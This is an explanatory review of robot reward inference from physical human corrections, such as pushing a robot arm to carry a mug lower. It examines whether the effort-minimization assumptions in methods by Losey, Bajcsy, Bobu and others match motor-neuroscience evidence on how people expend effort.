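# Do people minimize effort when they correct a robot? The motor control evidence and what it means for inferring intent

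## How a robot reads a push as evidence of what a person wants

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person applies to a moving robot to change what it does. For example, a robot arm might be bringing someone's coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table, but carrying it so high that the mug would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) used this case to pose a problem that roboticists have worked on since. The robot can measure the push, but it needs to estimate how the person would like the mug carried.

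Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. When a person pushes a robot, the usual methods assume that the person weighs a better result against the effort of pushing. Motor neuroscience, the study of how the brain controls the muscles, has tested very similar claims about human movement, though mostly in people correcting the movements of their own arms rather than a robot's.

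### Yielding to a push, and learning from it

Most robots that work in contact with people treat a push as a disturbance. The standard controller, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to a point travelling along the planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the long account of the method that began with the mug, write it as

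M(q̈ − q̈ᵣ) + B(q̇ − q̇ᵣ) + K(q − qᵣ) = uₕ

Here q is the actual position of the arm's joints, qᵣ is their planned position, and uₕ is the torque (turning force) that the person's push produces at the joints. The designer chooses the inertia M, the damping B and the stiffness K. If the person holds the arm at a steady distance from its path, the first two terms are zero and the push equals stiffness times displacement. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre at the hand, for example, a push of 10 newtons lowers the mug by 5 centimetres. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to its path and the mug is too high again. To keep the mug low, the person can hold the arm down until the task is over, or keep pushing.

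Losey and colleagues reason that the robot planned its path by maximizing some objective, so if a person has to step in, that objective was probably wrong. The robot should therefore revise it and carry the mug low for the rest of the task, without further help. This argument assumes the push is deliberate, and they claim only that pushes often are. If a person bumped the arm while reaching for a newspaper, the robot would also revise its objective.

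### The reward, and a person who mostly maximizes it

To revise an objective, the robot needs a form for it. A feature is a measurable property of the robot's path, such as the mug's closeness to the table or how upright it stands, which Losey and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. The vector φ collects the features at one moment, and a vector of weights θ states how much each of them matters to the person. The reward at that moment is

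r = θ·φ − λ‖uₕ‖²

The first term multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The second is the effort penalty, a positive constant λ times the square of the torque, so pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty. Unlike the robot, the person knows θ.

What remains is a rule that connects θ to behaviour. A perfect maximizer would always give the one best push, and a robot that expected such a person could make no sense of a slightly clumsy one. The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out worse ones:

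P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

β is the rationality coefficient. A β of zero models a person who acts at random, and an infinite β models a perfectly optimal one (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*).

A simple example shows how β affects the inference. Suppose the person either wants the mug low, in which case pushing down earns one unit of reward more than leaving the arm alone, or wants it high, in which case pushing down earns one unit less. The robot initially considers the two equally likely, and then the person pushes down. At β = 0, both kinds of person push half the time, so the robot learns nothing. At β = 1, a person who wants the mug low pushes 73% of the time and one who wants it high pushes 27% of the time, so the robot puts the probability of "low"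 at 73%. At β = 5, a single push raises that probability above 99%. A high β therefore lets the robot draw strong conclusions from little evidence, which is fine if people are that consistent. Since β multiplies the reward, doubling it has the same effect on the predicted behaviour as doubling θ and λ together, so under this model no number of pushes can distinguish a steady person with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences.

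Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula from the modest assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the probability distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation justifies the shape of the noise only if the margin is all we know about the person, and it doesn't show whether the reward in the formula is the right one.

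Losey and colleagues leave out β, which is equivalent to setting it to one. They use an action's long-run value as its reward, meaning the total reward from that moment on if the robot behaves optimally afterwards.

### From one push to new weights

A robot cannot feasibly compute those long-run values for a seven-joint arm, for every candidate θ, while a person is leaning on it. The practical method is a loop that uses whole paths instead of values and keeps a single best guess θ̂ of the weights instead of a probability for every possible θ.

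The robot first plans the path ξᵣ with the highest total reward under θ̂, where the total Φ(ξ) of each feature is its sum over the points of the path. It follows that path under impedance control. When the person pushes, the robot spreads the push along the planned path to get a deformed one:

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μA⁻¹Uₕ

Uₕ contains the person's torque at the present moment and zeros everywhere else, and μ sets how far a given push bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so that the path bends smoothly and its two ends stay fixed. The robot then assumes that the deformed path ξₕ is the one the person wants. This is the method's boldest assumption, because the person supplied only one force at one instant and the rest came from the designer's choice of μ and A.

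The noisily rational model now applies to paths. The person's intended path probably has a high total reward and probably stays near the robot's own, with λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖² standing in for the effort of the push. The exact probability involves every path the person might have intended, so Losey and colleagues approximate it around the planned path. They add a bell-shaped prior centred on the initial weights, whose width α says how far the weights may move. The most probable weights then follow from a line of calculus:

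θ̂(new) = θ̂(old) + α(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

If the deformed path has more of some feature than the planned path, that feature's weight goes up. The effort penalty drops out of this rule because it does not depend on θ.

In one example update, the robot plans to carry the mug at a constant height of 40 cm above the table, along a path of five points. Closeness to the table is 1 at the surface and falls steadily to 0 at a height of 50 cm. The person pushes down at the third point, which bends the path as follows.

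| Point on the path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned height (cm) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
| Planned closeness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Deformed height (cm) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | |
| Deformed closeness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The difference is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.4. If the push also tilted the mug a little, lowering its total uprightness from 5.0 to 4.8, the weight on uprightness drops by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.4, although the person very likely didn't mean to express a preference about tilt. The robot plans again with the new weights and carries the mug lower from then on.

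If the person had pushed twice as hard, the path would have bent twice as far, the difference in closeness would have been 1.6, and the weight would have risen to 0.8. Under this rule, then, a harder push counts as evidence of a stronger preference. But people may push hard for other reasons, for example because the robot is stiff, because they are startled, or because they generally push hard.

The robot could instead adopt the deformed path without updating its weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches using a simulated person who did not want coffee carried over a laptop. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop after four corrections, fewer than the robot that only deformed its path needed. Learned weights also apply to new tasks, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

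### The first test with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The later journal article reports the same experiment. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup in three 15-second tasks. It tilted the cup in the first, held it too high in the second and passed over a laptop in the third. Every participant did each task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that only yielded and sprang back. With the learning robot, people applied less total force and spent less time pushing, and the robot came closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it more predictable.

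The result is convincing evidence that learning from pushes saves people work, given how large the differences were in so small a group. It is much weaker evidence about how people push when no one tells them how. The researchers chose the objective, showed each participant the desired path beforehand, and asked them to achieve it with as little physical intervention as possible. Participants who pushed sparingly may only have been following that instruction. The study also measured effort as the total torque applied to the robot over time, so it could not detect work that a person's muscles did without moving the arm.

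### How corrections differ from demonstrations

A robot can also learn from a demonstration, in which a person guides the slack arm through a whole movement. Jeon and colleagues distinguish demonstrations from corrections by the options open to the person. Somebody giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, including paths to other destinations, while somebody giving a correction chooses only a displacement of the arm at one moment, which the robot's rule for bending paths turns into a path. Since every bent path ends where the original did, a correction carries no information about the goal. The robot also offers little resistance during a demonstration, whereas a person correcting it pushes against the controller's spring, and the force needed depends on the stiffness an engineer chose.

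Jeon and colleagues describe a more cautious reading of the same event, in which the person had only two options, the old path and the new one, and preferred the new one. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) take a similar approach in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They learned from 876 corrections by 120 people, assuming that each corrected path was better than the part of the plan it replaced, but not that it was the best path available. They also used the timing of each correction, on the hypothesis that the person had seen the robot's behaviour as getting worse until they stepped in. People paused the robot before correcting it, which removed much of the physical struggle that the effort penalty was meant to describe.

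The older approach is still in use. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) builds on a successor to it and tries to fix the ambiguity of physical corrections. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person might have intended any of these. In the paper's method, the person moves the laptop instead, while the robot's motion stays fixed. When a cup stood beside the laptop, none of the models tested could identify the laptop as what mattered from movements of the robot alone, but one could do so from edits to the scene. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so we don't know how ordinary users would divide their corrections between robot and scene.

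Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 does not infer a reward. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a handle to a robot arm so that a person could nudge it while it kept running its learned program. They recorded the motions and forces and trained a small add-on network to reproduce them. Training on about 50 corrected runs raised success at flipping up books and fitting a belt onto pulleys by more than 50%. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) estimate the contact force from the torques in the robot's joints and train a network to sort brief pushes into five commands: guide, yield, slow, stop and switch target. They point out that vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot motion, rarely take force as an input.

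Corrections of such models are also used to limit trial-and-error learning. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct a proposed action and how consistent the correction would be along each dimension of the action. It keeps the robot close to the human correction where people are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses human corrections to set the directions in which the robot may adjust its motion, and success at the task determines the adjustment. Both methods assume that corrections show where to look for a good action, which is a weaker assumption than treating each push as a nearly optimal choice.

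### Correcting a robot and correcting oneself

A corrective movement, unlike a physical correction of a robot, is an adjustment that people make to their own movement while it is under way, as when a hand veers back towards a cup after someone jogs the elbow. Most of the experiments on effort concern movements of this kind. Often a robot pushes the person, who tries to stay on course. The experimenter sets the target, so the goal is known and researchers examine how the person uses effort to reach it. Reward inference instead assumes an account of how people use effort and infers the goal from their behaviour. A person correcting a robot also has to move a machine with its own stiffness and its own plan, so findings from these experiments may not hold for physical corrections.

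Heald, Franklin and Wolpert (2018), in *Increasing muscle co-contraction speeds up internal model acquisition during dynamic motor learning*, used the typical apparatus. Participants made quick 12 cm reaches to targets on a display while gripping a robot handle that slid in a horizontal plane. The handle's motors could produce a force field, a rule that sets the force on the hand according to how the hand is moving. The force acted at right angles to the motion and grew with speed, at 16 newtons for every metre per second, so a hand travelling at 50 centimetres per second was pushed sideways with a force of 8 newtons. On some trials the robot instead confined the hand to a straight channel between stiff virtual walls, and the force that participants exerted against the wall showed how much of the field they had learned to anticipate.

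The handle measures only the combined effect of a person's muscles. Muscles can only pull, so they work in opposing pairs across a joint. The biceps bends the elbow, for example, and the triceps straightens it. The joint turns according to the difference between the two pulls. To record each muscle's activity separately, researchers use electromyography (EMG), which detects the muscles' electrical signals, usually through electrodes on the skin. Zhang, Tessari and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning of task-relevant stiffness in multiple directions*, used EMG to record four opposing pairs while people pressed on a robot handle. They described the human arm as a mass with a spring and a damper, the same form that impedance control gives a robot arm. EMG indicates how active a muscle is but does not directly measure its force or energy use. Researchers normally compare each muscle's activity with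 its own activity under a reference condition.

Two people might press on the mug-carrying arm with the same force but use their muscles differently. One uses mainly the muscles that press down. The other also tenses the opposing muscles, so the muscles that press down have to work harder to produce the same force. The robot's sensors register identical pushes, and λ‖uₕ‖² gives them the same effort penalty, but EMG would show much more muscle activity in the second person.

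## What the effort assumption does in the inference

The effort penalty λ‖uₕ‖² is part of the model of the person, but researchers have to simplify that model before a robot can use it. Losey and colleagues simplify it in a way that removes the penalty, while Bobu and colleagues, whose method builds on the same model, use the penalty to determine how much the robot relies on a push. A false assumption about effort therefore causes different errors in the two methods.

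### Why the penalty drops out of the weight update

Losey and colleagues start from the probability that a person with weights θ intends a path ξₕ when the robot plans ξᵣ:

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²) / Z(θ)

As before, λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖² is a proxy for the effort of the push. The normalizer Z(θ) integrates the numerator over every path the person might have intended, so that the probabilities add up to one. It depends on θ because a person with strong preferences has more to gain from pushing.

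To approximate this integral quickly, Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces the integral of a peaked function with the area under a bell curve fitted at the peak. They fit the curve at the robot's planned path. A person who intends that path does not push, so the effort there is zero and the exponent is simply θ·Φ(ξᵣ). If we treat the width of the curve as constant, as they do, the probability becomes

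P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξₕ) − θ·Φ(ξᵣ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

The robot now looks for the θ that makes this as large as possible. The first two terms in the exponent change with θ, but the third, the effort term, does not, because the push has already happened and both paths are fixed. If the effort term is −3 for one candidate θ, it is −3 for all of them, so it doesn't affect which θ the robot chooses. Leaving it out and adding the prior gives the basic update rule.

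There is a weak point in this derivation. Laplace's method needs the peak, and the planned path is the peak only for a person who is already content with it, who would have no reason to push. A one-dimensional illustration shows what the shortcut removes. Let a push of size u earn a reward of θu and cost λu². We can then compute the normalizer exactly, and the logarithm of the probability is, up to a constant,

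θu − λu² − θ²/(4λ)

This is highest at θ = 2λu, so the larger the effort penalty λ, the stronger the preference a given push implies. If we evaluate the normalizer at u = 0, as the shortcut does, the last term disappears. The probability then keeps growing with θ, and only the prior, with its width α, limits the estimate. Starting from a weight of zero, the robot arrives at θ = αu.

So α replaces λ in setting how strong a preference each newton of push indicates, and the designer chooses α without measuring anyone's effort. With the same prior, the exact calculation gives nearly the same answer only if λ is much larger than α, which means that people are so reluctant to push that they barely change the path.

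The robot does not use the penalty in planning either. To keep the computation manageable, Losey and colleagues have the robot plan as if it will finish the task alone, so it maximizes θ̂·Φ(ξ) and ignores any future pushes. The algorithm that ran on their robot arm therefore contains no λ. They note that they could have listed effort among the ordinary features, but wrote it separately to emphasize that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

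### How effort comes back in through the push

The update rule still takes the person's chosen push as its input. If people avoid effort, they will push more in directions where pushing is easy, and the robot will wrongly infer that they prefer those directions.

Suppose a person wants the mug both lower and farther away from them, and cares equally about the two. Let u₁ be the downward part of the push and u₂ the outward part. The reward is θ·u with θ = (1, 1), and λ is 1. For this person, a push outward takes four times as much effort as an equal push down, so the true effort is u₁² + 4u₂², or uᵀMu with M = diag(1, 4). At the best push, pushing slightly more in either direction would add as much effort as reward, so 2u₁ = 1 and 8u₂ = 1. The best push is therefore (0.5, 0.125).

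A robot that assumes equal effort in all directions computes θ = 2u and gets (1, 0.25). It infers that the person cares four times as much about height as about distance, when the person cares about both equally. If the features are how far the mug moves in each direction, the basic update rule gives the same ratio for any α. Using the correct M, the robot would compute 2Mu and recover (1, 1). The mistake does not come from noise, since this person optimized perfectly, and repeating the same push would give the same ratio.

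Losey and colleagues also propose a second rule, which updates only the feature that a push changed most. They designed it for accidental changes and tested it on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. When the robot learned from every feature at once, it picked up a false preference about distance from the person, and the simulated person had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 under the one-feature rule. In the example with unequal effort, though, the one-feature rule would credit the whole push to height and learn nothing about distance. The rule helps if the smaller part of a push is an accident but does harm if that part is small because the direction is harder, and the robot can't tell which is the case from the push alone.

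The penalty can assign different amounts of effort to equally hard pushes, because uₕ is a set of torques at the robot's joints. A torque is a force multiplied by the distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts. A 10-newton push along a line 60 centimetres from a joint produces 6 newton-metres there, and the same push 10 centimetres away produces 1. The penalty squares these torques, so the first push contributes 36 times as much at that joint. The penalty thus treats pushes in some directions as more effortful than others because of the robot's posture, not the person's muscles.

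### An inference that keeps the penalty

Effort can remain in the inference if the normalizer is handled differently, as Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) do in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. In their main task, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. For each candidate θ, the method adds up the rewards of the paths that follow each correction, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtracts a penalty on the total squared force of the pushes. It then compares this score with the highest score possible under that θ with the same number of corrections.

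In the one-dimensional example, the comparison by Li and colleagues gives a probability proportional to exp(−λ(u − θ/(2λ))²), which is highest when the push is the best one for θ. A candidate θ becomes less likely if the person pushed less or more than that. Li and colleagues reason that if a reward would have made the person's corrections unnecessary, it is probably not the true one. Finding the best possible sequence is slow, so they do it in advance for a small set of candidates.

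In a test with nine people and three candidate rewards, this method identified the right reward 82% of the time. A method that treated each push separately was right 31% of the time, about as good as guessing, and one that used only the final path was right 53% of the time. To redirect the bag, people had to push one arm first, which briefly stretched or squeezed the bag. A robot that considered only that push would conclude that they didn't mind stretching or squeezing it. The gain therefore seems to come from considering the pushes together. All three methods included an effort penalty, so the study doesn't show what the penalty itself contributed. The participants were also told to keep their effort low.

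### Wasted force as a sign of a missing feature

All these methods assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose a person wants the mug farther from their body, but the robot only has a feature for height. If the outward push also lowers the mug a little, a robot using the basic rule will infer that the person wants the mug low.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting such cases from how people apply force. They assume that a correction the robot can understand is informative "while also minimizing human effort". If an easier push would have changed the robot's features in the same way, the person probably meant something else. The derivation below follows the fuller version by Bobu and colleagues (2020), but uses rewards instead of costs.

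They treat the rationality coefficient β as something to estimate from each push. A low estimate means that the push looks random given the features the robot has. Estimating β and θ together would take too long during a push, so they split the problem by assuming that the person first chooses the features Φ_D of the bent path and then chooses a push that produces them. All the pushes that produce Φ_D earn the same task reward θ·Φ_D, so that reward cancels:

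P(uₕ | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖uₕ‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖u‖²) du, taken over the pushes u that produce Φ_D

In the update rule of Losey and colleagues, effort disappeared and the features remained. Here the task reward disappears and only effort remains.

Integrating over such a restricted set is awkward. Bobu and colleagues integrate over all pushes instead, with a heavy penalty on those that produce other features, and then apply Laplace's method. This time they fit the bell curve at the actual peak, which is u*, the least forceful push that gives the same features. The robot finds u* by numerical optimization. The result is

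P(uₕ | Φ_D, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖uₕ‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. The factor β^(k/2) appears because a more consistent person spreads their pushes over a narrower range, which makes each push within that range more probable. To find the most likely β, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

k/(2β) − λ(‖uₕ‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0

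β̂ = k / (2λ(‖uₕ‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The 2018 paper has the same formula without λ. It also prints the exponents with the wrong sign, which the 2020 paper corrects.

The following illustration uses k = 2 and λ = 1. The robot's only feature is height, and only downward force changes it.

| Downward force (N) | Sideways force (N) | Squared force beyond what was needed | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no upper limit |
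| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | no upper limit |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

With 1 newton of sideways force, β̂ is 1. With 4 newtons, β̂ falls to 0.0625, and the robot treats this as a sign that the person is correcting for something its features don't represent.

A straight downward push of 10 newtons scores as well as one of 5, because it takes twice the force to bend the path twice as far. The method therefore assumes less about effort than its description suggests. People may push as hard as they like, as long as they don't waste force in directions that leave the robot's features unchanged. However, β̂ depends on the absolute amount of wasted force, not its share of the push. A push of 10 newtons down and 2 sideways has the same direction as one of 5 and 1, but its β̂ is a quarter as high. A person who makes a larger correction will therefore look harder to understand,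 even if they aim equally well.

Bobu and colleagues estimate β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. This is a problem when someone wants to change two features at once. Suppose the robot has features for height and distance from a laptop, and the person pushes with 5 newtons in each direction to change both. For each feature alone, half of the push looks wasted, so β̂ is 0.04 for both, even though no gentler push would have changed both as intended.

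Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes where it did and another to the pushes where it did not. The robot compares the β̂ of each new push with both distributions to get the probability that it has the relevant feature. It then multiplies the basic weight update by a fraction between zero and one that rises with this probability. For example, if the basic rule would raise a weight by 0.4, a fraction of 0.1 reduces the increase to 0.04.

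### What the experiments found

Twelve people provided the pushes for these distributions. Each took hold of a seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup, and changed its height above the table, its distance from the person or the tilt of the cup. They corrected the robot once each time it performed the task, and the robot followed a fixed path without learning. Bobu and colleagues then computed β̂ as if the robot's model had included various subsets of the features, so the same push could be explainable in one calculation but not in another.

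β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplainable pushes it was close to zero, and for explainable ones it was higher on average and varied widely. The unexplainable pushes also changed the features that the robot did have, so the basic rule would have learned something false from them.

The difference in averages is convincing, but it is small compared with the spread. Relevance accounts for only about 2% of the variance in β̂ that the rest of the analysis leaves unexplained (F = 9.91, with 521 degrees of freedom). This suggests that a single push is a weak clue to whether a feature is missing.

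A user study then tested whether the clue was useful. Another twelve people, none of whom had used the robot before, corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. Each participant worked with a robot that took every push at face value and with one that used β̂. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the path they had asked for.

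When the robot lacked the feature, using β̂ reduced regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that used β̂ (p = 0.0046), though they did not find it better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because discounting a push keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't help it learn what the person meant.

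For these tasks, wasted force carries some information about missing features. This claim is weaker than the claim that people minimize effort. The method works if people waste more force when the robot lacks the feature they care about than when it has it, even if they waste some in both cases.

### How far calibration reaches

Most people probably push a little crookedly, which lowers β̂, but this should not distort the robot's conclusions because the researchers fitted the method to real pushes. Bobu and colleagues make this argument about λ. Doubling λ halves the β̂ of every new push, but it also halves every value in the calibration data, so the robot's conclusions stay the same. The same argument applies to any inefficiency that everyone shares. If all people add about 4 newtons of sideways force, explainable pushes in the calibration data will have a β̂ of around 0.06, and the robot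 will treat 0.06 as normal.

The user study gives this reply some support, because distributions fitted to one group of people worked for another. But both groups were small and used the same model of robot. The researchers also kept the positions of the objects and the person constant.

The cancellation is exact for λ but not for a shared habit, because the habit also makes missing features harder to detect. Suppose a wish the robot has no feature for adds 4 newtons of sideways force. If everyone habitually adds 1 newton in the same direction, that wish lowers β̂ from 1 to 0.04, a factor of 25. If everyone habitually adds 4 newtons, the same wish lowers it from 0.0625 to about 0.016, only a factor of 4. Calibration gives the robot a normal value of β̂ to compare against, but it can't undo this loss of sensitivity.

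Calibration helps even less with differences between people. If the people in the calibration data typically waste 1 newton and a new user habitually wastes 4, that user's β̂ will be a sixteenth of the usual value on every push. The robot will learn little from this person, however clear their wishes are. The same could happen when someone moves to the other side of the table, where a downward push may come with a different sideways force, or works with a stiffer robot that takes more force to move.

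Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the noisily rational model. They also could not automate the calibration, and they warn that without it the choice of λ can strongly affect the results.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. The robot in the user study only learned less. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot assumes that it lacks a feature and asks the person to teach it one by guiding the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. The paper's formula for β scores the bent path and contains no force term. But if such a robot judged people by wasted force, it could ask someone who pushed crookedly to teach it a feature that doesn't exist.

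### The same estimate without force

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) derived an estimate of the same form for people who steer a simulated arm with a keyboard, where there is no push to measure. They replaced excess force with excess task cost, meaning how much worse the person's path is than the best path to a goal the robot knows. In one test, they steered the arm along an ideal path to a goal the robot did not know. The probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1 because that goal fitted the motion better than the alternatives. But β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so a robot using it would have left the person in control. A robot can therefore detect that it has misunderstood without assuming anything about muscular effort, provided the task costs describe what people are trying to do.

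Bobu and colleagues also leave force out of their model of demonstrations. They reason that a person guiding a slack arm cares mainly about where it goes, not how much force it takes to move it. The robot instead compares the reward of the demonstrated path with those of 1,500 other paths. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights. But when they started from a different position, some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop.

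Even without the force penalty, the method still depended on how people move. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, the best path according to the robot's feature was to drop to table height at once and stay there. Most people instead lowered the arm gradually, which Bobu and colleagues describe as a smoother and more natural motion. The robot treated the difference as noise and needed several people's demonstrations before it clearly favoured the correct weights.

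## What effort is, and whether people minimize it when they reach

People who guide a robot arm down to a table gradually, instead of dropping it at once, may be saving effort, depending on what counts as effort. Motor researchers use the word for at least five quantities, and which of two movements takes less effort can depend on the quantity chosen.

### Five quantities called effort

| Quantity | What it is | How researchers measure it |
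|---|---|---|
| Force on the outside world | The push or pull of the hand on an object, often squared and added up over time | A force sensor in a handle, or the torques at a robot's joints |
| Squared muscle activation | How active each muscle is, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), squared and added up over muscles and time | Usually a simulated arm, with EMG as a rough check |
| Mechanical work | Force times the distance moved in the direction of the force | Recordings of force and motion |
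| Metabolic energy | The chemical energy the body uses | The oxygen and carbon dioxide in the person's breath |
| Felt effort | How costly a movement seems to the person making it | Choices between movements |

The effort penalty λ‖uₕ‖² uses force on the outside world, which a robot can sense. Researchers who simulate human movement more often use muscle activation. According to *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* (2025), 73% of the papers that optimize a movement have the simulated person reduce effort or energy. The most common measure is

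effort = Σ aᵢᵖ

where aᵢ is the activation of muscle i and p is a power, often 2. Suppose two muscles could do a job at half activation each, or one of them could do it alone at full activation. With p = 2, sharing the job cuts the effort from 1 to 0.5. With p = 10, which some researchers use, it cuts the effort from 1 to 0.002. A high power therefore penalizes mainly the hardest-working muscle, which has more to do with avoiding fatigue than with saving energy.

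Another problem with mechanical work is that it can be negative. Lifting a half-kilogram mug by 40 centimetres takes about 2 joules and lowering it takes about minus 2, so the total is zero. But muscles use energy both to lift a load and to control its descent. Berret, Darlot and colleagues (2008), in *The Inactivation Principle*, therefore count all work as positive and call the total "absolute work". Even this is zero when someone holds the mug still at arm's length, although their muscles are using energy.

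Metabolic energy includes all the energy the body uses, but researchers usually average it over minutes of breathing, so they can't tell how much a single push used.

Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, measured felt effort by having people try two reaches against a resisting handle and then repeat the one that had seemed easier. The researchers adjusted the resistance until the two reaches felt equally effortful. Reaching 120 millimetres against 6 newtons felt the same as reaching 200 millimetres against 6 newtons in the same time, although the longer reach takes 1.2 joules of work against the handle and the shorter one only 0.72. If the resistance on the shorter reach rose to 8 newtons, that reach should feel harder than the longer one while still taking less work (0.96 joules).

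### Signs that people save effort

*Reduction of Metabolic Cost during Motor Learning of Arm Reaching Dynamics* (Huang, Kram and Ahmed, 2012) measured how much energy people use as they learn a new movement. Fifteen people breathed through a mouthpiece while they reached back and forth over 20 centimetres, at first freely and then in a sideways force field like the one Heald and colleagues used. The field raised their metabolic power, minus the resting level, from 0.38 to 0.54 watts per kilogram of body weight. After 500 reaches in the field, it had fallen to 0.43, and their sideways error had fallen from 8.8 to 1.4 centimetres.

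In the second half of the training, metabolic power fell from 0.50 to 0.43 watts per kilogram, and it fell in 13 of the 15 people. Over the same period, muscle activity, which Huang and colleagues recorded in seven of them, did not change detectably. The force with which people countered the field rose from 13.2 to 15.3 newtons. Effort therefore rose if measured by force, did not detectably change if measured by muscle activity, and fell if measured by metabolic power.

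The fall in metabolic power is evidence that practice reduces the energy needed to reach, but it doesn't show that people were trying to save energy. Anyone who learns to anticipate a force has fewer errors to correct, and may save energy as a side effect. Metabolic power also fell during the first block of ordinary reaching, before the force field was turned on. That fall was about 0.10 watts per kilogram, nearly as much as the 0.11 during learning, so part of the saving may have come from getting used to the task.

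Arm movements with and against gravity provide a more specific test. Gaveau, Berret and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues*, asked 15 people to swing a straight arm through 45 degrees at the shoulder towards 17 targets, in directions from straight up to straight down. The hand had to follow an arc, so people could choose only the timing. Someone who cared only about smoothness would spend half the time speeding up and half slowing down in every direction. Someone saving effort would let gravity do some of the braking on the way up and some of the accelerating on the way down, and so would spend less of an upward movement speeding up. People's timing varied with direction much as the effort-saving model predicted, with an average correlation of 0.82.

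To test whether this asymmetry comes from the muscles and nerves rather than from planning, Gaveau and colleagues studied 11 people in an aircraft that gave them about half a minute of weightlessness at a time. An asymmetry due to the nerve cells that drive the muscles should have persisted, and one due to the way muscles produce force should have vanished immediately. Instead, the asymmetry lasted through the first two periods of weightlessness and was gone by the third, after about 30 movements. This suggests that people plan their movements around gravity and revise the plan when gravity changes. *Comparing arm to whole-body motor control disambiguates age-related deterioration from compensation* (2026) found that younger and older adults use gravity equally well to save muscular effort in arm movements.

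The model that fitted these results minimized absolute work, a measure of effort, plus a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The penalty was included because minimizing effort alone usually fails to produce movements as smooth as people's.

Smoothness may save energy, however. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and Kuo (2021) had ten people swing both arms back and forth at frequencies from 0.58 to 1.36 cycles per second. People made smaller swings at higher frequencies, so that they did mechanical work at a constant rate of about 1.2 watts, but their metabolic power rose from 5.3 to 19.0 watts. Wong and colleagues explain the increase by the energy muscles use to move calcium when they switch on and off. They take this energy to be roughly proportional to how fast the force changes. After subtracting the energy expected for the mechanical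 work, they attribute 74% of the energy used at the highest frequency to these changes in force.

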